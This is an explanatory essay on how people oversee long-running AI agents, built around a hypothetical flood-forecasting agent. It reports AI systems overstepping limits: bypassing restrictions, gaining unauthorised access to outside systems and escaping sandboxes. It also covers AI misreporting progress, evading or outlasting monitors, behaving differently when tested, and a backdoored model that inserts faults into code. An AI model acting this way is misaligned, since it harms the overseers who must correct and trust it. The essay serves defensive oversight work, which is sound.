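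The team knew the laboratory's usual method, so their audit caught the agent that had used one fly to represent the whole group. A colleague who took over the flood run without knowing how the agency treats faulty gauges could read the same log as the hydrologist and see nothing wrong. Passi and Singh add that the records an auditor needs are often scattered across plans, tool calls and the agent's stored notes.

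To monitor the agent's work while it was under way, the lead researcher relied on a few simple plots. In one task, the agent had to label whether a fly's leg was on the ground or in the air at each moment of its walk. It had to calculate the leg's speed from its position, smooth out the noise, apply a cutoff and ignore any period when the fly wasn't walking. The researcher accepted that a trained classifier might also work, but he liked the cutoff because he could see it as a line on the graph. A plot like this can quickly expose some errors, but it can still look normal when every label is one frame out.

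The team argued about steering, or shaping the work before it starts. A minimal prompt gave the agent only the goal, the data and the form of the result. A maximal one added the intermediate steps, file conventions and ready-made code. The project's supervisor worried that so much help could "smuggle a solution" into the test. In one small experiment, the agent did slightly better with the maximal prompt but cost more because it used more text.

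The hydrologist could fairly give the agent part of the method, because she isn't running a test. But that would take her time, and she can't specify a method that nobody has found yet. She could instead leave the method open but state in the brief what any acceptable method must do, such as never using rain that fell after the forecast. When she returns, she can check the work against that requirement, whichever method the agent used.

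Passi and Singh conclude that people can intervene usefully only if they understand the system, can see what it is doing and have real control over it. They found that the companies that build agents tend to provide ways to intervene, such as pause buttons, but neglect the understanding and visibility people need to know when to use them. They also want organisations to decide in advance who may halt an agent, withdraw its access or demand that it repeat the work. A colleague who covers for the hydrologist on day seven without that authority may be blamed for a failure she had no power to prevent. Passi and Singh call a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", an established term.

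### A note for the sixth morning

A returning overseer needs the original brief, because her memory of it has faded and the agent may be working from an altered version. She also needs the decisions made since her last visit and the options the agent rejected, or she will see the current state of the run without understanding the reasons for it. Each important result should come with evidence she can check directly. The agent should also list what it is unsure about, since the next problem often comes from one of those uncertainties.

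Nielsen (2025), in *Slow AI*, proposes a similar summary for people returning to a long-running AI task. His version also includes the cost so far and what will happen if the user doesn't reply, so that a busy person knows whether a question can wait. Nielsen, a software usability specialist, offers this as design advice and hasn't tested it experimentally. He does describe returning to a finished research task after a day of other work and struggling to remember what he had wanted from it.

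A poor note for day six might read:

> I've made great progress! Forecast error is now 20% lower than with the original model. I fixed gauge 14, improved the training setup and tried several alternatives, which did not help. I have stayed within both limits. Next I will keep tuning. Nothing is blocking me.

Every sentence could be true, yet the hydrologist can't tell from it that the flood forecasts have become worse. A better note about the same run might read:

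> The harness inserted this brief from your file, unchanged since day 1: "Reduce the error of the river forecasts. Do not touch the live warning system. Leave the last two years of data unused." On three earlier years that I kept out of training, average error is 4.4 cm, against 5.5 cm for the original model, but in flood hours it is 60 cm, against 50 cm. Log entry 5,480 has the command and the full output. Since yesterday, I have changed the training so that every hour counts equally; flood hours used to count ten times as much. This lowered the average error and probably made the flood forecasts worse. Restoring one settings file undoes it. I also spent two hours on a separate model for floods, using three rivers, and stopped because they had only eleven floods between them. I did not try combining the floods from all twelve rivers. The access logs, attached by the harness, show no connection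 to the warning system and no reads of the reserved data since day 1. I have doubts about one correction: on day 3 I lowered gauge 14's readings by 30 cm after comparing them with the next gauge upstream, and nobody at the agency has confirmed it. Should flood hours count for more than ordinary hours? If you do not answer by noon, I will check other gauge records and leave the training unchanged.

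The hydrologist can read this in just over a minute, and what had looked like good news is now a problem she can act on. She can restore the old training settings and tell the agent to try the flood model again with all twelve rivers. The agent had abandoned that idea after two hours, much as the agents in the shadow evaluations dropped promising approaches on weak evidence.

The harness supplies the brief and the access logs, so the agent can't omit or soften them. The agent still chooses what goes in the rest of the note, and could fill the section on doubts with trivial ones. The overseer may also check less when the note is thorough. She should therefore open log entry 5,480 herself, then pick a past flood the note doesn't mention and look at the forecast for it.

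Before she stops for the day, she can spend two minutes writing her own note about what she suspects, why, and what she expects to find the next day, and attach an unchanged copy of the plot she was looking at. In the morning, that plot may help her recover her train of thought in a way that the agent's newest graph can't.

A colleague who takes over on day seven has no earlier reasoning to recall when she sees the plot, so she needs the reasons written out and a short conversation with the hydrologist before the hydrologist leaves. In that conversation, the colleague should explain in her own words what the agent is doing and what would make her stop it, so that the hydrologist can correct her.

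## Automated monitors that judge the whole course of the work

No person examines the hydrologist's flood run between one morning and the next, but software can. A trajectory monitor is an automated reviewer, usually a second AI model, that reads the sequence of an agent's actions so far and judges whether it is leading to an outcome the overseer would not accept. By contrast, the classifier in Anthropic's auto mode checks one action at a time.

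OpenAI describes the difference as one between two questions: "is this action allowed?" and "what outcome is this sequence of actions working toward?"

### Four acceptable steps

Suppose that on day three the flood agent downloads the agency's published annual reports to find out when technicians moved the gauges. The reports contain a table of each river's highest level in each month, and the agent copies it into a file. On day four it writes a short program that compares forecasts with the table to flag absurd ones. On day five it runs the program on twelve versions of the model and keeps the one whose forecasts best match the table.

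A reviewer could reasonably approve each of these steps. Reading published reports is ordinary research, and checking for absurd forecasts is good practice. But the table includes the last two years, so the agent has used flood peaks from the reserved period to choose between versions of the model. The final test will make the chosen version look better than it is. The access logs look normal because the agent never opened the reserved files, and keeping those files on a separate machine would not have helped.

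The agent may not have intended any of this. To catch it, a monitor has to connect the dates in a table from day three with a choice made on day five and compare both with a limit in the brief, so it needs all three at once.

A monitor of this kind usually works in a cycle. The harness sends it the brief and the record of the run, and the monitor returns a judgement, often with a severity level. Depending on the judgement, the harness lets the agent continue, stores a warning or pauses the run. AiNews describes an earlier OpenAI monitor, built on GPT-5.4 Thinking, that receives the full record of each internal coding session, including the agent's reasoning and the output of every tool.

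Rereading the full record after every step takes a lot of compute. If a run has 1,000 steps of 500 tokens each, the final record is 500,000 tokens long, but the monitor would process about 250 million tokens over the run. Developers can run the monitor less often, or give it the latest steps and a summary of the rest. But a monitor that runs once a day may raise the alarm too late, and a summary of day three might mention a table of river levels but omit the years it covers.

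A monitor that sees the whole record may still overlook something. Anthropic tested this for its risk document on Claude Mythos Preview, a model that its staff were already using for tasks lasting hours or days. A monitor caught 87% of the bad behaviour in 20 difficult cases, each tried three times. The rate fell to 63% when the researchers put 200,000 tokens of harmless text before each case, and to 32% when they also put another 200,000 after it.

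Anthropic considers the last condition less realistic because its monitor runs many times during a long record and would normally reach a bad action soon after it happened. On another set of cases, the same kind of monitor caught 87% whether 200,000 or 400,000 tokens of harmless text came first, so the effect of length depends on what the monitor has to detect. The annual-report problem is probably one of the harder kinds to detect because the evidence is spread over three days.

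### OpenAI's long-running model

In 2026, OpenAI had an internal model designed to work alone for very long periods. It disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a famous problem in geometry. OpenAI later reported that during limited, monitored use inside the company, the model took actions its users had not allowed, sometimes by getting past technical restrictions. OpenAI's existing tests had not revealed this behaviour, and the company paused access to the model.

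OpenAI then built new tests from the incidents. Each test puts a model in a situation like one where an earlier model misbehaved, and records what it does. OpenAI wanted the tests to resemble real use in content and length. It reports that improving the model's results on these tests also made the model safer in real use. At this stage, OpenAI also gave the model the extra training to help it remember instructions.

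OpenAI also added a trajectory monitor, which looks for signs that the model is bypassing a safety boundary or a limit set by the user. The monitor can pause a session and alert the user, who then examines the session and can let it continue if the alarm was false. To make this review easier, OpenAI gave users a better view of the model's actions and the monitor's interventions.

Before restoring access, OpenAI recreated situations in which the model had misbehaved and ran it again with the new safeguards. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions than before, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. It then restored limited access and had seen no serious circumvention several weeks later. The first version of the safeguards was deliberately cautious, and OpenAI was still working to reduce unnecessary interruptions.

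The replay is encouraging, but OpenAI's account leaves out most of what an outsider would need to judge it. The company describes the sample only as "a small set" of situations and gives neither an exact catch rate nor a false-alarm rate. Its description would fit a rise from 2 catches in 10 to 6 in 10, or from 50 in 100 to 95 in 100.

OpenAI notes that the model did not necessarily attempt the same unwanted action again in the replay, because models behave somewhat randomly and the reconstruction was imperfect. The situations also came from failures that OpenAI had already noticed, so the set excludes any misbehavior that nobody spotted the first time. A monitor may be most likely to miss those cases.

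People could also disagree about what counts as low severity. In one missed case, the model's commands were hanging, and it issued a command that would have ended every process it had permission to end on that machine. The command timed out and had no effect. In another, the model explored other machines belonging to its user without a good reason, and tried unsuccessfully to enter machines belonging to other employees. Neither seems to have done much harm. But an overseer who wants to know what an agent might attempt could take both more seriously. Similar exploration on the flood agency's network could reach the live warning system.

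### Tests built from failures

Anthropic also wrote new tests after its models gained unauthorised access to outside companies' systems during cybersecurity exercises that were connected to the internet by mistake. Anthropic says its audits before release had given no warning of misbehaviour this severe. One of the new tests is a security exercise with a faulty set-up and no permitted solution, so a model has to either give up or break the rules.

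Such tests are more realistic than invented ones because the situation has occurred. The flood agency could make one from the annual-report episode by giving a new agent a similar table and checking whether it notices the dates. But the agent might pass and still find another way to spoil the final test. If developers also train a model on the same cases, a good score may show only that it has learned those cases.

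Monitoring can sometimes catch what tests miss. In an exercise described in the Mythos Preview document, Anthropic trained a model to start putting faults into code only after it had worked through several contexts that shared a memory file. The kind of audit Anthropic runs before release missed the problem, but its monitoring caught it. A long run with stored notes has the same structure, and few short tests would reproduce it. The problem was easier to catch than it might have been because Anthropic hadn't trained the model to hide what it was doing.

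### When most alarms are false

Suppose an organisation oversees 1,000 long runs, and 10 of them contain a serious breach. Its monitor raises an alarm on 90% of the runs with a breach and on 5% of the runs without one. That makes 9 correct alarms and about 50 false ones, so only about 15% of the alarms are real. The general formula is:

share of alarms that are real = *pc* / (*pc* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

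Here *p* is the share of runs with a serious breach, *c* is the catch rate and *f* is the false-alarm rate.

Raising the catch rate barely changes the result. Even if the monitor caught all ten breaches, only 17% of its alarms would be real. For half of them to be real at the original catch rate, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.9%. If there were only one breach in 1,000 runs instead of ten, fewer than 2% of alarms would be real.

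A monitor with these figures can still be useful. If a person spends half an hour on each alarm, she needs about 29 hours to check them all, or a little over three hours for each breach she confirms. Reading all 1,000 runs would take much longer. Breaches also make up 15% of the runs she reads, compared with 1% of all runs.

False alarms do more damage when they stop the work. Long runs also give a monitor more opportunities to be wrong. If it wrongly pauses a clean run with a probability of 0.5% in each hour, the chance of at least one false pause in 100 hours is:

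1 − 0.995^100 ≈ 39%

If the flood agent is active for 60 of its 240 hours, and the monitor checks it only during those hours, the chance of at least one false pause is 26%. Reducing the chance over 100 hours to 5% would require an hourly rate of about 0.05%, or one false pause in roughly 2,000 hours.

These figures assume that the hours are independent. In practice, false alarms probably cluster, because the same harmless habit can set off the monitor repeatedly. They would then interrupt fewer clean runs, but an unlucky overseer might get six false alarms in a day.

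If a false alarm paused the flood run at six in the evening and the hydrologist didn't look until nine the next morning, the run would lose 15 hours. She could have the monitor alert her at home, but she would be on call every night. It would be less disruptive to pause the run only for something urgent, such as an attempt to reach the warning system, and keep other alarms for the morning. The annual-report problem can wait, because she can discard the version of the model that the agent chose and have a fresh session repeat the choice without the table, losing perhaps a day of work.

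### How quickly an alarm leads to action

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, explains how the company combines monitoring with training, isolation and safeguards that block dangerous actions. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news account of the document, OpenAI now monitors all internal use of its most advanced models that involves tools. It describes monitoring as one of several layers, so that if one fails, another can limit the damage or alert someone.

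An agent can keep working long after a monitor raises an alarm. On 20 September, an OpenAI agent in training sent questions to a chatbot outside the environment that was supposed to contain it. The monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began investigating three minutes later, but OpenAI stopped the work only after two and a half hours. It then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October while it investigated.

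The monitor was quick, and most of the delay came after a person had started looking. An agent working at the pace of the one that ran an app business would make about 117 more tool calls in two and a half hours. OpenAI now stops work automatically when it detects that a model in its research environment has reached the internet. 日本時事新聞 reports that a central control can also halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction to stop, even if the researcher's own program has no way to stop it.

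Automatic stopping works well when the signal is clear. In an environment where internet access isn't permitted, a connection has few innocent explanations. The flood agency could likewise stop the work automatically if the agent connected to the live warning system. It couldn't do this for the annual-report problem, because the only sign of trouble is the relationship between several ordinary actions, and a monitor sensitive enough to flag it would probably flag many harmless sequences too.

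The number of false alarms depends as much on the number of agents as on the length of the run. According to the document, OpenAI had 10,000 agents work together on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. At a false-alarm rate of 0.5% per agent per hour, a monitor would wrongly pause 50 of them every hour.

### What a monitor inherits from its model

Most trajectory monitors are language models, so they can have the same weaknesses as the agents they check. OpenAI used GPT-5.4 to review its own agents, and Anthropic used Claude Opus 4.6 to monitor Claude Mythos Preview. Models from one company share much of their training. If the flood agent misses the fact that the annual reports cover the reserved years, a monitor built on a similar model may miss it too.

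Suppose an agent overlooks 10% of its own serious mistakes and a monitor misses 10% of the mistakes it reviews. If their errors are independent, 1% of mistakes escape both. If they tend to miss the same mistakes, as many as 10% could escape both. Finding the true figure for a given pair of models requires testing them together.

A monitor might also deliberately overlook misconduct by another copy of the same model, though Anthropic considers this unlikely. Its researchers spent tens of hours reading records by hand, many of them chosen without using the monitors' scores, and found few important misses and no sign of deliberate tampering. They also ran a few artificial scenarios in which a Claude model acting as a monitor might be tempted to protect another copy of itself, and saw nothing concerning. Anthropic acknowledges that these scenarios were probably unrealistic and that another Claude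 model did most of the grading.

Many monitors also depend on what the agent writes while it reasons. A model that writes down its intention to cheat is easier to catch, and 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI tests its models for this during training and before release. But if developers penalise a model in training whenever a monitor flags it, the model may learn to hide misconduct rather than stop it. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* says the company modified a classifier for use in training so that it would not give the model an incentive to evade monitoring.

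The flood agency could use a monitor from a different company, which would probably share fewer of the agent's blind spots, but the agency would then have to send its data to that company as well. The hydrologist can also supply knowledge that both models lack. For example, she could tell the monitor that any figure from the last two years counts as reserved data, wherever the agent finds it. With this instruction, the monitor might have caught the annual-report problem on day three, when the agent copied the table.

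### Who reviews the monitor

At OpenAI, the user who receives an alert decides whether to continue the session. She knows the task, so she can often recognise a false alarm quickly. But she also wants the work finished, and if five out of six alarms are false, she may dismiss them out of habit. If developers use her decisions to adjust the monitor, careless dismissals could make it less sensitive to real breaches, much like the feedback loop Mitchell and colleagues describe.

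For much of its internal work, Anthropic instead uses specialised monitors, which read the records after the agent has acted and do not interrupt it. When Anthropic wrote the Mythos Preview document, the monitor that read both the agent's output and the material the agent had received flagged about 1% of the traffic. A second automated stage discarded 95% of those flags, and software then ranked and summarised the rest. Across all the monitors, researchers reviewed about 50 trajectories a week.

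A small team can manage that number, but each stage can miss something important. To test the second stage, Anthropic mixed five known bad transcripts into a day's traffic, and the stage flagged four of them for a researcher. With only five cases, the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 28% to over 99%.

The second stage also dropped two real incidents that the first had flagged, in which Mythos Preview accidentally deleted large numbers of computing jobs. Anthropic thinks this happened because the second stage concentrated on the most dangerous kinds of behaviour. Anyone overseeing ordinary work would want to know about such accidents, so a system tuned to detect a hostile AI may be a poor choice for the flood agency. The system did find several of the most important dangerous actions the model took during internal use, and some dishonesty that nobody had otherwise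 noticed.

Checking the alarms can't reveal what a monitor failed to flag. In the example with 1,000 runs, the monitor misses one breach among the about 940 runs it did not flag. A person who read 50 of those at random would have about a 5% chance of picking the run with the breach, and might then fail to notice it. Planting known faults is a much more efficient way to estimate how many a monitor misses, but it works only for the kinds of fault that somebody has thought to plant. Anthropic's own catch rates, for example, were mostly high, but one strategy that a METR tester devised got past its monitors nearly every time.

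A monitor also can't judge records it isn't given. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a July search of roughly 141,000 transcripts that found three incidents. The search had left out some transcripts from exercises that also had internet access, and in August a fourth incident, from January, was found among them. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude's review of those found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

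The wider search is good evidence that there were not many similar incidents, as long as the initial scan recognised the signs and Claude judged them correctly. In the flood run, the equivalent gap would be a helper agent whose work the harness leaves out of the main log. Before the run starts, the hydrologist should check that the monitor receives every agent's records.

### Whether monitoring can support a claim of low risk

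Companies also use evidence from monitoring in public arguments that their models are safe enough to use. Anthropic published its latest such argument on 14 August 2026. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" in February to "low". Misalignment here means that a model has aims or tendencies its developers didn't intend.

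Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) bases this rating on the claims that its models are unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly and very unlikely to have severe hidden misalignment across a wide range of situations. The rating also rests on Anthropic's safeguards, including monitoring, which the report considers likely to prevent a catastrophe if a model is misaligned only in certain situations, but only "somewhat likely" to prevent one if hidden misalignment appears everywhere.

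Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed this argument for METR. Their best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities, and less because of safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

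Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they did not test the monitors for the review. Anthropic could veto the review or redact any part of it, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers say they changed none of their conclusions.

A claim that a model is low-risk can depend heavily on assumptions about its behaviour. In the earlier Mythos Preview document, for example, Anthropic argues that monitoring after the fact doesn't have to catch a misaligned model's first serious attempt, because the model would probably make more than one. Anthropic assumes that the model decides independently at each of many opportunities whether to make an attempt. Even at the rate that maximises the chance of exactly one attempt, the document says, the model will more often than not make either none or at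 least two.

This is correct but less reassuring than it sounds. At that rate, the model makes no attempt 37% of the time, one attempt 37% of the time and two or more 26% of the time, so when it makes any attempt, it stops at one about 58% of the time. A model that acted more rarely would be even more likely to stop at one. Anthropic adds that a model is unlikely to settle on exactly this rate. A model that misbehaved often would give a monitor many chances to catch it.

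The argument also applies only to harm that people can reverse or survive once they discover it. Anthropic's change in rating between February and August concerned the risk of catastrophe, which can be low even when there are many smaller breaches. A single use of the reserved river data would be one such breach, and if the monitor misses it, the agency may adopt the wrong model and never find out.

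## Whether close checks at intervals can catch drift

If the monitor misses a problem on the flood run, the next chance to catch it is the hydrologist's half-hour the following morning. She is relying on checks at intervals, also known as intermittent supervision. The case for it has four premises:

- Drift leaves traces that a reviewer can see at a checkpoint, a planned moment when she examines the run.
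- The reviewer compares the work with the original brief.
- Any harm before the next check is limited and reversible.
- The agent behaves the same between checks as it does when it expects one.

If all four conditions hold, drift can last only until a check catches it, and the overseer can then undo the damage. She can choose what to compare the work with and what the agent can access, but she has less control over what traces it leaves and how it behaves overnight.

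### Traces that last until morning

Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that AI systems produce extensive logs and other intermediate output, which makes their work easier to audit than the same work by a person. If a human modeller quietly dropped a difficult river, the only sign might be a missing row in a spreadsheet, whereas the agent's log would contain the command that dropped it. The result didn't show the fruit-fly mistake that Passi and Singh describe, but it was obvious from the procedure.

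But a trace helps only if someone recognises it. Chan and colleagues also warn that growing output, time pressure and lack of practice could make errors harder to spot. Passi and Singh add that a very reliable agent can be harder to oversee than an unreliable one, because people become complacent. The flood agent left traces on three days when it copied river levels from the annual reports, but each looked like good practice.

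The hydrologist can detect drift without having to recognise it in the raw log if she can turn her brief into questions with definite answers. Asking "Does any file the agent made contain a date from the last two years?" would have revealed the copied table, even if the copying looked innocent. But she can write such questions only for departures from the brief that she can imagine.

For the rest, the agency needs to know how often its reviewers catch drift. Chan and colleagues propose that companies look back at how well their oversight worked, although they expect this to take more effort than the other oversight measures they recommend. If the agency re-examined old runs and found ten departures, six of which a reviewer had caught at the next check, it would estimate a catch rate of about 60%. The true rate would probably be lower, because the estimate leaves out departures that nobody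 found.

### The brief or yesterday's work

A reviewer who compares each day's work only with the day before can miss small changes that add up. Suppose the hydrologist questions any rise of more than 5% in the error during floods, and the agent's changes raise it by 3% a day. Each morning she compares the error with the previous day's and finds nothing to question. After nine checks, it has gone from 50 cm to 65 cm, a rise of 30%. If she had compared it with the original model's error each time, she would have noticed on the second morning, when the total rise passed 6%.

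If a reviewer accepts any change up to a fraction ε between checks, the change she could accept over *n* checks is:

largest unquestioned change = (1 + ε)^*n* − 1

With a 5% tolerance and nine checks, that is 55%.

The same thing can happen to the wording of a goal. "Reduce the forecast error" might become "reduce the average error", then "reduce the average error on rivers with good data", and finally "tune the model for the lowland rivers". Each version is close to the one before, but the last is a different job from the first. Menon and colleagues found that agents that took over a history that had already drifted often continued the drift, so yesterday's state can mislead the agent as well as the reviewer.

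Holding the agent to the original brief on day six may seem unreasonable, because the hydrologist wrote it before anyone knew that gauge 14 had moved. If she insisted on every word, she would block good revisions to the plan.

She can deal with this by keeping a dated list of the changes she has approved, with her reasons, and comparing the work with both the brief and the list. The approved changes could also add up to drift, for example if nine small amendments together abandoned the aim. A colleague who hasn't followed the run could read the brief and the whole list in five minutes and say whether they still describe the same job. The original forecasting model is also a useful standard because it doesn't change during the run.

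### What can go wrong in a day

The flood agent can work on copies of the data and the model, and the harness can save a version every hour. If the agent drifts overnight, the hydrologist can go back to the last good version and lose less than a day's work. A daily check is fairly safe for work that stays inside a closed workspace like this.

But agents often act outside their workspace. Shi and DiFranzo (2026) point out in *When Agents Act Unwatched* that restoring a code repository doesn't take back a message the agent has already sent. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, describes a real case in its *Incident Report*. On 28 July 2026, its security team noticed unusual data transfers during a cybersecurity evaluation with internet access. Agents had been taking unsanctioned actions directed at real people and organisations. The technical report,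 quoted by Willison, dates the activity from 25 July and counts 19 instances across 122 attempts. The agents' efforts failed, and AISI knows of no real harm, but the activity had gone on for about three days before anyone noticed.

An overseer can respond by limiting what the agent can access and requiring a check before any action that can't be undone. Shi and DiFranzo recommend checkpoints before consequential or hard-to-reverse changes, when uncertainty is high, and when an action affects people other than the one who delegated the work. They argue that a check after a payment records consent too late.

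They also examined 63 public papers and documents about agents. Of these, 40 clearly described how the agent's use of tools was controlled, but only 6 made clear where the checkpoints were, and only 2 made clear how to recover from a wrong action. They chose documents with plenty of technical detail, and developers may not describe every control they have, so these figures don't show how many systems lack such controls.

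The agency can reverse misuse of the reserved river data by going back to an earlier version of the model, but only if the hydrologist finds out about it.

### Whether the agent behaves the same between checks

Most of the known causes of drift don't depend on whether anyone is watching. If an agent loses a limit during compaction, copies the pattern of its earlier actions, or misreads a vague instruction, the problem is present during checks as well as between them.

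But models can often recognise a test, and some may behave better when they do. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 models records of conversations and agent work and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. The score is the chance that a model rates a random test record as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would give 50%. The models scored between 76% and 89%, and the newest model from each of three major companies did better than its predecessors. The study did not measure whether models behave differently when they recognise a test.

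Models may also recognise a test without mentioning it. Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, cite an AISI comparison of two Claude models. When asked afterwards, Claude Opus 4.6 identified tests 45.5% of the time, compared with 12.5% for Opus 4.5. But it mentioned being tested unprompted only 2.3% of the time, compared with 11.0% for Opus 4.5. An overseer who found no remarks about being watched in the log would therefore learn little about whether the model had noticed.

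Looking inside the model doesn't yet solve this. Donnelly and colleagues trained a model to add a specific symbol to its answer whenever it thought a prompt was a test, without mentioning the test in its reasoning. None of the three kinds of method they tried for reading the model's internal activity could reliably predict when the symbol would appear.

Other models openly say that they are being tested. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 does this significantly more often than earlier models. According to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), one outside evaluator declined to assess a leading model's alignment because the model so often said it was being tested.

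The evidence on whether suspecting a test changes a model's behaviour is mixed. In *SayDo* (2026), a benchmark of how safely models control robots, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the hazardous episodes where it suspected a test and 39% of those where it didn't. Two other open models also acted unsafely less often when they suspected a test. But these are correlations, and *SayDo* does not treat suspicion as a systematic influence on the results. In one episode, a model considered that it might be expected to refuse, decided that it was probably expected to do the task, and did it. Donnelly and colleagues also cite a study in which adding or removing remarks about testing changed open models' answers only slightly, if at all.

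Models are often unsure whether they are in a test, which would make it hard for them to save misconduct for real use. In *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026), models that had been told they were talking to real users still put the chance of a test at 15% to 55%. But suspecting a test doesn't always improve behaviour, because an agent that wrongly believes nothing is real can become more reckless. In the cybersecurity incidents that Anthropic reported, the models had been told they were in a simulation when they were on the open internet.

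This uncertainty is less reassuring for the flood run, where the agent must send the hydrologist a progress note every morning and can read that timetable in its instructions. A more direct test would compare an agent's behaviour just after a human check with its behaviour just before the next one, but none of these studies did that.

A hydrologist who checks on the agent at nine in the morning can also read what it did at three, whereas a restaurant inspector sees only what the kitchen does during the visit. If the harness keeps a complete log that the agent can't alter, the only actions the hydrologist can't review are those that leave no record. She should therefore choose some of the hours she reads at random, instead of always reading the last few before the check.

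### How often to check

An overseer can use a simple model to work out how often to check, provided its premises hold. Suppose drift starts at random, λ times per hour on average. The overseer checks every *T* hours. Each check takes her *c* hours and catches any drift under way with probability *d*. Each hour of drifted work does as much damage as losing *h* hours of her time.

Drift that starts at a random moment goes on for *T*/2 hours, on average, before the first check. If that check misses it, it continues for another *T* hours until the next, and so on. The average number of misses is 1/*d* − 1, so:

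mean delay = *T*/2 + *T*(1/*d* − 1) = *T*(1/*d* − 1/2)

As long as drift is fairly rare, the total cost per hour is the cost of checking plus the cost of drifted work:

cost per hour = *c*/*T* + λ*hT*(1/*d* − 1/2)

Longer intervals reduce the first part of this sum and increase the second. The total is lowest when the two parts are equal, which gives:

best interval = √(*c* / (λ*h*(1/*d* − 1/2)))

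Suppose each check takes half an hour (*c* = 0.5), drift starts once every 100 hours (λ = 0.01), and each drifted hour takes up an hour of the overseer's time (*h* = 1). The best interval between checks is then about 8 hours if a check catches drift 80% of the time, and about 4 hours if it does so 30% of the time.

The drift rate is the hardest of these numbers to choose. If the flood agent makes 2,000 decisions in ten days, one drift per 100 hours is close to the highest rate consistent with Claude 3.5 Sonnet's clean record in the trading simulation. If the true rate were a tenth of that, the best interval at an 80% catch rate would be about 26 hours, and the hydrologist's daily check would be almost ideal.

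The drift rate could also be higher. OpenAI found that over half of its researchers' successful four-to-eight-hour tasks involved a human intervention. Many of those interventions probably had causes other than drift, but if all of them had corrected drift, the rate at the flood agent's pace would be roughly 0.08 per hour, and the best interval between checks would be about 3 hours.

A moderate error in the interval adds little to the total cost. Checking twice or half as often as the best interval calls for raises it by 25%. Because the best interval depends on the square root of the drift rate, the estimated rate would have to be off by a factor of four to put the interval off by a factor of two. With the assumed numbers and an 80% catch rate, daily checks would let drift last 18 hours on average, and their total cost would be 64% higher than that of checks every 8 hours.

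More thorough checks can also save time overall. Suppose a half-hour skim catches drift 30% of the time and an hour-long review catches it 80% of the time. The best interval is about 4 hours for the skims and 11.5 hours for the reviews. At those intervals, the reviews would take about 2.1 hours of the overseer's time per day, compared with 2.9 for the skims, and drift would last less than 9 hours on average instead of about 12.

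### Where the model breaks

The formula treats each check as an independent chance to catch the drift, but a reviewer may miss the same drift every time. Suppose the hydrologist catches 80% of drifts at the first check and never catches the other 20%, because she doesn't know that the annual reports cover the reserved years. Her average catch rate is still 80%, so the formula gives a mean delay of 6 hours for checks every 8 hours. But a drift she never catches lasts until the end of the run, an average of 120 hours if it is equally likely to start at any point in the ten days. The true mean delay is therefore about 27 hours, and checking every 4 hours would cut it only to about 26. Adding a second reviewer who knows different things would help much more.

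The formula also assumes that damage builds up steadily. A false flood alert does most of its harm in the first few minutes, so it hardly matters whether the next check is one hour away or twenty. Periodic checks come too late for acts like this, so the agency has to block them or require approval beforehand.

Finally, the catch rate is fixed in the formula, so a low rate means that checks should be more frequent. If the rate is low because the reviewer is tired, more checks could lower it further, as the fall in refusals among Anthropic's testers suggests. Suppose she catches 60% of drifts when she checks three times a day but only 30% when she checks six times. The mean delay then rises from 9.3 hours to 11.3, although she spends twice as long on checks.

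### An experiment on the timing of checks

Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *When Should Users Check?*, tested a timetable for checks based on a similar idea. They drew on reliability engineering, where researchers have long calculated when to inspect railway tracks, drains and the like. They first watched eight people supervise agents. When a result was wrong, people typically went through the steps from the beginning to find the error, corrected it and had the agent redo everything after it. Seven of the eight disliked checking only at the end.

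The team then built a model that schedules checks to minimise total expected time, including time spent finding errors and redoing work. In an experiment, 48 participants finished tasks 13.5% faster with these intermediate checks than with a single check at the end, and 39 preferred the intermediate checks.

This supports checking during a task, but Zhou and colleagues compared their timetable only with a single check at the end. They also describe long agent tasks as lasting 10 to 30 minutes, and someone supervising for half an hour doesn't forget the plan overnight or tire of the job over a week. No published experiment appears to vary the timing of human checks over runs lasting weeks.

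### Fixed, random and triggered checks

An overseer can also choose what sets off each check. The waits below are for drift that starts at a random moment.

| Type of check | When it happens | Mean wait for the next check | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | At the same time every day | 12 hours | The agent can predict it |
| Random within each day | Once in each 24 hours, at a random time | 14 hours | It may come at night |
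| Fully random | At any time, once a day on average | 24 hours | Some gaps are very long |
| Event-triggered | When a chosen sign appears | Depends on the sign | It misses drift that gives no sign |

Fully random checks tend to catch drift late because drift is more likely to start in a long gap than in a short one. With an average of one check a day, about one gap in twenty would last more than three days. Choosing a random time within each day avoids most of this problem and adds only two hours to the average wait between the start of drift and the next check, compared with checking at the same time every day.

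Checking at random times would matter most if the reviewer could see only what was happening at that moment. Since the hydrologist has a log, she can check at a fixed time and pick random parts of the log to read. Adding a second fixed check at 5 p.m. would help her more than randomizing the time. It would cut the average wait for a check from 12 hours to 6.7, though it would leave a 16-hour gap overnight.

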